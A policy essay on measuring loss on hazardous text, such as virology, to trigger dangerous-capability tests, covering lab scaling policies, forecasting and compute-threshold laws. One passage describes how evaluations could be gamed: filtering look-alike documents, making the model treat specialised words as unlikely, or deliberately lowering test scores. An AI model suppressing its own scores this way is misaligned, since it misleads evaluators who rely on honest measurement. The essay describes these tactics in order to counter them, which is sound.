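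Finally, the developer can convert a domain loss into effective compute, using the same kind of comparison as the compute slowdown in the filtering experiments. If the last fully tested model had a domain loss of $L_{h,0}$ and the new one has $L_h$, then

$$K_h = \left(\frac{L_{h,0} - E_h}{L_h - E_h}\right)^{1/\gamma_h}$$

$K_h$ is the factor by which the developer would have needed to multiply the older model's training compute, using the baseline method, to reach the new domain loss. It puts different subjects on one scale, which makes it convenient for a company policy.

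### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute. Anthropic also aimed for the tests to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level, so that it couldn't pass that level between two rounds of tests.

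Anthropic (2026) reports that during the policy's first year, its tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to provide the sixfold margin. The company couldn't predict the margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to a measure of domain loss. It required comprehensive testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model tested this way. This meant either that the model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute on automated tests in "risk-relevant domains", or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. During pretraining, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on "a weighted aggregation of datasets" relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. Anthropic called this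 an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

The same policy defined training pauses in terms of effective compute. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until it had added that security.

A weighted aggregate can hide a narrow gain, just as the average over all pretraining text can. If the aggregate combines ten equally weighted datasets, one of them on virology, a 0.2-nat fall in virology loss would lower it by 0.02 nats. For a model like Chinchilla, a fourfold increase in compute lowers average loss by about 0.034 nats, so if the aggregate behaved similarly, the virology gain alone would not trigger testing. A separate trigger for each dataset would fix this but cause more false alarms.

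Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced this scheme. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no compute multiple that triggers testing. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis of an individual model in two situations:

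- It publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

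The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly". The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic discovers halfway through training that a model has learned an unexpected amount of virology, it may well test the model privately, but the policy wouldn't require a separate public analysis before release for that reason alone.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

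OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a lower multiple. OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Because capabilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate, a rise in any one category of risk was enough to trigger its commitments, which avoids the problem with a weighted aggregation.

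Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, set the highest compute multiple of the three. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The table converts these multiples into time and into the rarity of what a model might learn between tests. The time figures use the estimates in Anthropic's 2025 policy that frontier training compute had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018 and that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold. The rarity figures assume that the whole gain comes from raw compute, that model size grows with the square root of compute, and that the power law from the biography experiments holds.

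| Policy | Increase in effective compute between tests | Time at the earlier pace | How much rarer the learnable facts become |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3 months | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | 4-fold | 7 months | 2.2 times |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 9 months | 2.8 times |

OpenAI no longer uses a multiple to decide when to test its models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, along with some internal agents and major changes to existing models. Each goes through automated tests with preset scores that indicate a possible dangerous capability, and OpenAI can then have experts investigate. It will also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The change log doesn't mention the twofold rule, but OpenAI may have dropped it because,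 according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning now let the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

Direct tests can change a company's assessment quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

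Google DeepMind has also revised its policy, most recently in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### What could go wrong

Even when every paper in a collection is hazardous, loss on ordinary wording can obscure loss on the facts. Measuring loss on fact-bearing tokens or correct answers largely solves this, but an average over facts can still hide whether the model has learned the few that matter most. It would help to report how many facts the model has learned, for example by counting those whose key tokens it gives a probability above one half. It would also help to have experts list the most important facts in advance.

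If test text leaks into the training data, a model looks more knowledgeable than it is. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because papers also circulate as preprints, translations and long quotations. Passages that experts write for the test and never put online are safer. Developers can also have experts reword the published passages. If a new model beats the reference curve by much more on the original wording than on the reworded version, it has probably memorised the original.

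A model may learn a subject abruptly between checks. Scoring takes so little compute that the developer can do it very often within a run. Abrupt learning is harder to catch between one model and the next. A somewhat larger model may learn most of what its predecessor missed, as in the biography experiments. Training a few models of intermediate size would help to show where the jump begins. A buffer would also help, if developers could work out how large to make it. Gains from reinforcement learning and tools come after pretraining, so they need separate tests.

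A new tokenizer can shift the reference curve, but developers can correct for this by measuring loss in bits per byte. Loss also tends to drop near the end of a run, when developers reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore looks worse than a finished model that used the same compute, so developers should compare it with checkpoints from the same stage of earlier runs.

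Changes in the training data are harder to account for. A developer who adds a lot of virology could train small reference models on the new mixture, but their curve would already include the effect of the extra virology, so comparing the large model with it would miss that effect. It is better to keep both the old and new curves. A gap from the old curve shows the combined effect of new data and new methods, while a gap from the new one shows that the large model has learned more than expected from the small ones. A policy can also respond to the data directly. For example, METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, applies stricter measures to models with more specialised training on biological data than a typical language model.

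Storing the corpus is risky, since a well-organised collection of weapons-related text would be valuable to a thief. Developers can reduce the danger by using proxy knowledge, as the WMDP benchmark does, but they then learn less about the hazard. Alternatively, a government body could hold the text, score the model on secure computers and return only the average losses. Nuclear weapons would probably require this because, as OpenAI points out, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. There is some precedent for sharing such sensitive material. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic kept a confidential list of specific weapons capabilities that concerned it and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

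Developers might also tune their models to score well on this measure, especially if a bad result delays a release. They could filter out documents that resemble the test text while leaving the same knowledge elsewhere in the training data. They could also raise the loss artificially by making the model treat a few specialised words as very unlikely. An outside body could make this harder by keeping the test text secret and replacing it regularly. It could also train a copy of the model briefly on related text before scoring it, since suppressed knowledge should return more easily than knowledge the model never had. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied a similar principle to its full tests, which used models without safety training and accounted for what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning a stolen model.

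### A worked example

Suppose a developer forecasts an average loss of 1.90 nats for a checkpoint and measures 1.90. On hazardous virology text, the reference curve predicts a loss of 2.2 nats, but the measured loss is 2.0. Earlier models typically fell within 0.03 nats of the curve, so the 0.2-nat gap is nearly seven times the usual scatter and is very unlikely to be noise.

A 0.2-nat gap on such a small share of the text would change the average loss too little to detect, so the average loss is not evidence for or against this result.

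The gap is hard to convert into effective compute because the result depends on the loss floor for virology text. With an exponent of 0.178, the domain loss is what the developer would have expected from 2.8 times as much compute if the floor is 1.0 nats, 6.6 times if it is 1.5, and 18 times if it is 1.7. A fourfold trigger would go off only in the last two cases. If the developer can tell clearly from earlier models how steeply the domain loss falls near its current level, the range narrows to between about 6 and 8 times, because a higher floor then implies a larger exponent. But a frontier model may well have a lower domain loss than any earlier model, and the developer then has to extrapolate the slope.

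The developer can conclude that the model predicts this text better than expected for its scale, but not why. If facts make up 5% of the tokens, the 0.2-nat gap could come from a 4-nat improvement on the facts and none on the rest, or from a 0.21-nat improvement on ordinary wording and none on the facts. The gap would also be the same if a tenth of the documents had leaked into the training data and the model had memorised them, reducing its loss on them from 2.2 nats to 0.2. Further measurements would help to separate these explanations.

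| Further result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Loss is near zero on a few documents and on trend for the others | Copies of the test text leaked into training |
| Loss on fact-bearing tokens is on trend | The model has learned vocabulary and style |
| Loss on harmless virology papers is also 0.2 nats below trend | The mixture contains more or better virology text |
| Loss on fact-bearing tokens is several nats below trend | The model has learned facts about the hazard |

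If loss on the hazardous text falls, a leak of that text into the training data would be a fairly reassuring explanation, as would the model getting better only at the text's style. More virology text in the training mixture would not be reassuring, because a model that has become better at virology in general may also be better at the dangerous parts. Unless the developer can quickly confirm a harmless explanation, they should start full testing of the checkpoint and check what has changed in the data.

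Low loss on hazardous text doesn't establish that a model can help someone make a weapon, because knowledge doesn't guarantee skill or uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly warns that some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has it.

A domain loss of exactly 2.2 nats would have meant only that the model knew about as much virology as its scale predicted. It would not have shown that the model was safe, because for a large enough model that amount could already be too much.

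## Forecasting when a model will become dangerous

A developer can measure domain loss only after training has begun. Before then, when deciding whether to pay for a run or how much security to build, they need a forecast. A forecast that starts from training compute has to go through several steps:

$$C \to L \to L_h \to S \to U$$

Training compute $C$ predicts average loss $L$, which predicts loss on hazardous text $L_h$, which predicts a test score $S$, which predicts uplift $U$. Researchers have studied the steps from compute to average loss and from loss to test scores in detail. They know much less about the step from average loss to loss on hazardous text, and very little about the step from test scores to uplift.

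### From compute to loss on hazardous text

Marin's forecast of average loss was within 0.2%, but an error of about 1% may be more typical when a run differs from the pilots. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports errors that large for billion-parameter models, where the longest pilot run used about 10 tokens per parameter and the full run used about 130. Every training recipe finished within 1% of the lowest loss, so the forecast error was as large as the differences between recipes. The recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest test scores.

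A developer can use the reference curve from earlier models to estimate loss on hazardous text from average loss. This works only while the training data stays much the same, and developers often change their data between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data is fixed.

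### Loss on matched text and test scores

The main early evidence that loss predicts scores is a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. It covered 31 base models with between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general models from families such as Llama, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen and Yi, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. For each area, the researchers collected roughly 100 million characters of text that was probably too recent for the models to have trained on. They measured loss in bits per character and gave every model the same amount of context.

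| Area | Text used to measure loss | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | Python code | 3 | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

The study's main figure of about −0.95 is therefore right for mathematics but slightly too strong for the other two areas. The mathematics fit also excludes the three Qwen models, which scored higher than expected from their loss and had apparently been trained on some of the benchmark questions. Excluding them makes sense for studying the general relationship, but a forecaster can't know in advance which models will be exceptions.

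The correlation between loss and benchmark scores depends on how closely the text used to measure loss matches the test. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages. For the exam-style benchmark MMLU, it strengthened from −0.890 with web pages to −0.930 with textbooks. For knowledge tests, it stopped strengthening once the sample of web text reached about 3 million characters.

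Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models that haven't yet acquired the ability being tested. This is a serious limitation for forecasting danger, because the forecaster wants to know when a model will first acquire an ability.

### When scores don't follow a straight line

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, questioned the straight line for programming. They tested newer code models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on several programming languages and on explaining, repairing and reasoning about code as well as writing it. They first trained each model briefly on up to 4,995 examples so that it wouldn't lose points for badly formatted answers. The logarithm of the score then had a correlation of −0.956 with loss, which implies

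$$S = a\,e^{-bL_h}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Suppose a model's score doubles from 20% to 40% as its loss falls by a certain amount. A straight line predicts 60% after another fall of the same size, while this curve predicts 80%. A forecaster who used the straight line would expect a dangerous score too late.

The paper by Xuyang and colleagues reports a typical error of 0.057 for their curve and 0.115 for a straight line. The first error seems to be in the logarithm of the score and the second in the score itself, so the lower number doesn't clearly show that the curve fits better. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially code repair, than for all tasks combined. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that loss isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's programming ability.

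Individual tasks can behave much less predictably than an average. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. For one reading-comprehension test, which of two training corpora was better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or code.

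*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar problem in chemistry, where larger models had lower losses but their performance varied substantially from task to task.

These results don't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, who studied well-trained models and mostly averaged several benchmarks. But a test of one dangerous skill is a single task, and a developer may have only a few earlier models to fit a trend to. In one set of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, a task showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but the trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses.

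### Better measures than the average

Forecasts improve when researchers measure loss on the text that matters most for a task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard tests of science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the scores. This correlation is much weaker than the one in the 2024 study, probably because the models had different post-training and the web text was a poor match for the tests.

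Patel and colleagues then ran the models over solutions written by stronger models. They recorded statistics such as how often a model's most likely token matched the one in the solution, in some cases giving rare tokens more weight. A combination of these statistics had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on tests they hadn't used to choose it. In a separate experiment, they used such statistics to forecast scores later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute.

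*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses losses on individual tokens. Its neural network predicted scores on 66 tasks 44% better than curves based on average loss.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts in which AI agents had successfully fixed software, and measured base models' loss on a single action, the first edit that made the program pass its tests. Ranking ten models by their loss on that edit, given everything before it, had a correlation of 0.964 with their later scores as coding agents. Averaging the loss over every step in the transcript lowered the correlation to 0.915. HumanEval, an older test of writing short programs, had a correlation of −0.394, so it was useless for predicting those scores.

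A developer could apply this method to hacking, because software can check whether an exploit works. It would be much harder to apply to biological weapons. The developer would need records of successful attempts and a way to identify the decisive steps, and those records would be extremely dangerous to keep.

### Choosing between versions of one model

A measure that ranks ten different models well may fail to distinguish between versions of one model. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tried measuring loss on the decisive steps of agent transcripts while developing Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Of the ways they tried to measure loss on these transcripts, this one correlated best with results after post-training. But neither it nor their other base-model measures were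 reliable enough to guide decisions about the training recipe, so they gave each candidate the same fine-tuning and tested the result.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers scored 23 checkpoints on 22 benchmarks, fine-tuned each one briefly, and then tested them on 13 benchmarks for finished models. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.796 among the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 among the ten later ones. The top checkpoint before fine-tuning fell to third in the earlier group and sixth in the later one.

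These were benchmark scores, not losses. Some of the reordering may be noise, because the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and the later checkpoints differed by only 1.2 points before fine-tuning. Still, between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, scores before fine-tuning barely changed, while scores after fine-tuning rose by 2.4 points. A developer who watched only the pretraining scores could have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

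More pretraining doesn't always lead to better results after fine-tuning. The final checkpoint did best in *No Second Run*, but *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that, after the same mathematics training, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on hard science questions, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

The learning rate can also make loss a poor guide to later ability. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) tried several learning rates while training a 30-billion-parameter model further on Cantonese text, and the run with the second-highest loss got the best benchmark score. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained without the usual reduction in learning rate could perform poorly after pretraining but best after fine-tuning.

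### Carrying an error through the chain

Suppose a developer forecasts an average loss of 1.90 nats, a virology loss of 2.2 nats and a score of 60% on a virology test. If the errors at each step are independent, the standard error of the score is

$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{b^2\left(a^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_h^2\right) + \sigma_{\text{fit}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_L$ is the error in average loss, $a$ is how much the virology loss changes per nat of average loss, and $\sigma_h$ is the scatter of the virology loss around its usual relationship with the average. The score changes by $b$ points per nat of virology loss, with a scatter of $\sigma_{\text{fit}}$ points.

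A 1% error in average loss gives $\sigma_L$ = 0.019 nats. For illustration, let $a$ be 1.5 and $\sigma_h$ be 0.03 nats, the scatter in the previous section's example. The other two values come from Huang and colleagues' data. A straight line through their knowledge scores has a slope of 1.4 points per 0.01 bits per character, or about 50 points per nat if a token averages four characters. The scatter around that line is 1.9 points.

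| Step | Error after this step |
|---|---|
| Compute to average loss | 0.019 nats |
| Average loss to virology loss | 0.041 nats |
| Virology loss to test score | 2.8 points |

The 95% range is therefore about 5.5 points either way, or roughly 54% to 66%. Forecasting average loss as accurately as Marin did would narrow it only to about 4.8 points either way, because most of the error comes from the later steps.

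A change in the training data could matter much more. If extra virology text lowered the virology loss by 0.2 nats, the expected score would rise by 10 points, putting it well outside the range.

How far an error of 5.5 points shifts the forecast date depends on how fast scores rise with compute. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute lowers average loss by about 0.053 nats at Chinchilla's scale, which raises the score in this example by about 4 points. If effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, as Anthropic's 2025 estimates imply, the forecast date could be wrong by about 16 months either way. Scores rose faster in the Llama 1 family, where the 65-billion-parameter model scored 11.6 points higher on the knowledge tests than the 7-billion-parameter model. If the larger model used about ten times the compute, the error is closer to half a year.

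This range covers only the test score, and there doesn't seem to be a published curve that converts scores into uplift. After the laboratory trial with 153 novices, it was still uncertain whether existing models helped at all, and a perfect forecast of their test scores wouldn't have resolved that.

### Warning of a sudden gain

Forecasts from loss work best when ability improves gradually. When ability improves abruptly, a developer may get more warning from a change inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, a simple skill. When a sequence of tokens repeats, a model with this skill predicts that the same token will follow it as before.

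Induction depends on a component that forms earlier in training and carries information about each token to the next position. Howe trained 30 very small two-layer models on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random seeds, and they acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. An alarm based on the earlier component gave a median warning of 975 steps. The best rule based on training loss gave 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight.

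Both rules ranked the runs equally well by when the skill appeared, with a correlation of 0.977. The loss rule was accurate, but it detected the change only when it was already happening. Correlations alone would not have shown this difference.

Howe also forecast when the skill would appear, using ranges 300 steps wide. The skill appeared within the forecast range in all 15 held-out runs and in 19 of 20 runs under two new sets of conditions. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the interval between the alarm and the skill. A proportional rule worked better, since the alarm typically came after about 84% of the time the skill took to appear. If the same proportion held in a large run, the developer would get about nine days' warning of a capability that emerged on day 60.

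False alarms were a problem in one setting. Howe designed a language in which the early component was useful for a different purpose, then trained ten models that couldn't learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten. Requiring a simultaneous change in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms.

The early component also appeared before induction in public Pythia and OLMo models with up to about a billion parameters. However, each model provides only one run, so these results can't show how accurately the method predicts timing.

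To use this method for virology, forecasters would need to know which internal changes come before a dangerous skill, and nobody knows this for most dangerous skills. They would also need models that can't acquire the skill, to measure false alarms. Models trained on filtered data could work, but training enough of them at frontier scale would be very expensive.

### Forecasting rare harmful answers

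A different kind of forecast starts with a finished model and doesn't use loss. A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts and see no harmful answers, but users may send it millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate how the model will behave at that larger scale.

For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give a particular harmful output. They then fit a curve to the highest probabilities and extend it to more prompts. Because the probability of any complete answer is usually tiny, they focus on informative keywords within it.

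Suppose that 1% of test prompts have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and that the worst of 1,000 prompts has a chance of about one in 30,000. Sampling one answer to each prompt would almost certainly reveal nothing. But the negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a quarter, from 13.8 to 10.4, between the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of a million prompts will have about a 1-in-80 chance of producing the harmful output.

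The researchers could predict how often prompts above a chosen level of risk would occur, even when the test sample contained none. The predictions depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities and therefore greatly underestimated how often they would occur.

This method could help a developer decide whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for release. It assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts, but an attacker may search for prompts more likely to elicit harmful answers. It also predicts whether the model will give an answer, but not whether the answer will work or what knowledge the next model will have.

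### Forecasts for particular thresholds

For hacking, the most practical forecasts extend the trend in test results instead of starting from loss. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, and wants to know when a model will complete half of them. If the developer starts from GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon of 3.1 hours and uses the slower published doubling time of eight months, the forecast is about 30 months after that model. If the developer instead starts from its 10.5-hour horizon with a larger token budget and uses the faster doubling time of 4.7 months, the forecast is about nine months. The forecasts differ more than threefold, mostly because of choices about how to test the model and which period to fit the trend to.

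For biological weapons, forecasting when a model will match experts on a virology test is no longer much use, because o3 already has. The main uncertainty now is whether models help people with limited training enough to cross developers' thresholds, and reducing it will take larger trials. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of people without models succeeded. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Developers would probably have released newer models before such a trial finished.

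## What this means for laws based on training compute

Lawmakers have to decide which models need oversight before anyone knows what those models can do. Several laws use training compute for this purpose. A developer who trains a model with more than a set number of operations takes on extra duties, such as reporting to a regulator or testing for dangerous capabilities. The inference behind these laws resembles the forecasting chain in the previous section, but it goes through general ability instead of loss on hazardous text:

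$$C \to L \to G \to R$$

More training compute lowers average loss, lower average loss goes with greater general ability, and greater general ability goes with greater risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends laws based on training compute but describes much the same chain. It concludes that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations is perfect.

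Training compute is a weak signal for narrow dangerous capabilities mainly because general ability doesn't reliably predict them. Two models with the same compute, loss and general ability can know very different amounts of virology if their training data differed. A small model with little general ability can also be strong in one field.

Training compute predicts dangerous capabilities well in ordinary general models. Ren and colleagues found that chat models trained with more compute usually scored higher on the WMDP biology questions. But that result is weak evidence about models with unusual training data.

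### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ | A model that generates text, speech, images or video usually counts as general-purpose | In use since 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information | In force |
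| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Duties similar to California's | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters, its training data and its number of users.

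The Commission's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, comes from guidelines published in July 2025 and helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can do only a narrow task doesn't qualify as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. Neither EU threshold may therefore apply to a large model of DNA sequences.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amendment to the Act also took effect that summer, but it mainly delayed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring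 and credit decisions (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, but the most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

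The department must review these definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three. These criteria don't include how well a definition separates dangerous models from harmless ones, although the department must take the scientific literature into account.

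The department can only make recommendations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and excluded models below the compute threshold. California therefore has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model (distillation trains a new model on a larger one's outputs), if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

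California may soon go further. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. They were proposed in November and are not law.

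Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that an updated FRONTIER Act in Congress would set a federal minimum for AI legislation. Anthropic's separate draft bill would use a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). AI safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

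Sacks is probably right about any threshold that never changes. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the same run would cost about $700,000 in 2031.

### The biological-sequence threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the main example of a compute threshold for one kind of data. This threshold applied to models trained with more than 10²³ operations on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. Developers had to tell the government about these models, describe how they protected them from theft, and share the results of safety tests. When Heim and Koessler wrote, one model had reached this threshold by outside estimates, and no developer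 had officially reported reaching the order's general threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

A lower threshold for sequence models made sense because they use much less compute than language models, but it would have been a poor guide to which ones were dangerous. The largest Evo 2 model used about 20 times more compute than the threshold, although its developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter protein model with about a sixteenth of the threshold compute, yet it learned a lot about retroviruses from a small number of sequences.

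The word "primarily" also left a gap. A developer could train a model on 60% text and 40% biological sequences with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and cross neither threshold, although training on the sequences alone would take hundreds of times as many operations as the lower threshold. The lower threshold also wouldn't apply to a language model trained further on virology papers, because papers are text.

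Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds for biological models made sense. They noted that researchers had published little on scaling laws for these models and that data quality matters more for specialised tools than for general models. These tools also need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers. At the prices above, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

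### Compute as a first filter

The main advantage of compute is that a regulator can know it early, because developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Domain loss and capability tests are more closely related to danger, but they require test material that may itself be sensitive and access to a model that has at least begun training.

Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year, and the owner of the data centre would know about it.

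A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually ends up with a less capable model, but could probably lower a test score on purpose without making the model much less useful. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

Heim and Koessler want compute to identify models for reporting and testing, and the test results, rather than compute, to determine which safeguards a model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Similarly, the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, though a popular platform isn't necessarily harmful.

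A simple calculation shows why a crude filter can be worthwhile. Suppose testing a model costs $c$, the model has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, and testing a dangerous model would prevent harm worth $B$ on average. Testing is worth its cost if

$$p > \frac{c}{B}$$

If testing costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, a regulator should want a test whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%. The policy would still make sense even if as many as 999 of every 1,000 tested models were harmless. Pointing out that a threshold covers many harmless models is therefore a weak objection to it, as long as the only consequence is a test.

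The same formula explains why regulators don't require full tests of every model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 Transformer essay, concedes that testing every model might find some dangerous ones that a threshold would miss. But it would also require thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no such risk, and many startups couldn't afford them.

This defence largely answers the problem of narrow capabilities for models above the threshold. Compute doesn't have to predict what a model knows about virology if crossing the threshold triggers a good virology test. Below the threshold, nobody has to run the test, so it matters much more that average loss is a weak signal for narrow capabilities.

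### Criticisms

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by the language model developer Cohere, argues that compute is only one influence on capability. Better data, better architectures and training after pretraining can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. Risk also depends on what is in the training data and how people use the model. Cohere warns that developers could manipulate their compute figures to stay below a threshold, and that regulators could neglect harms that smaller models already cause.

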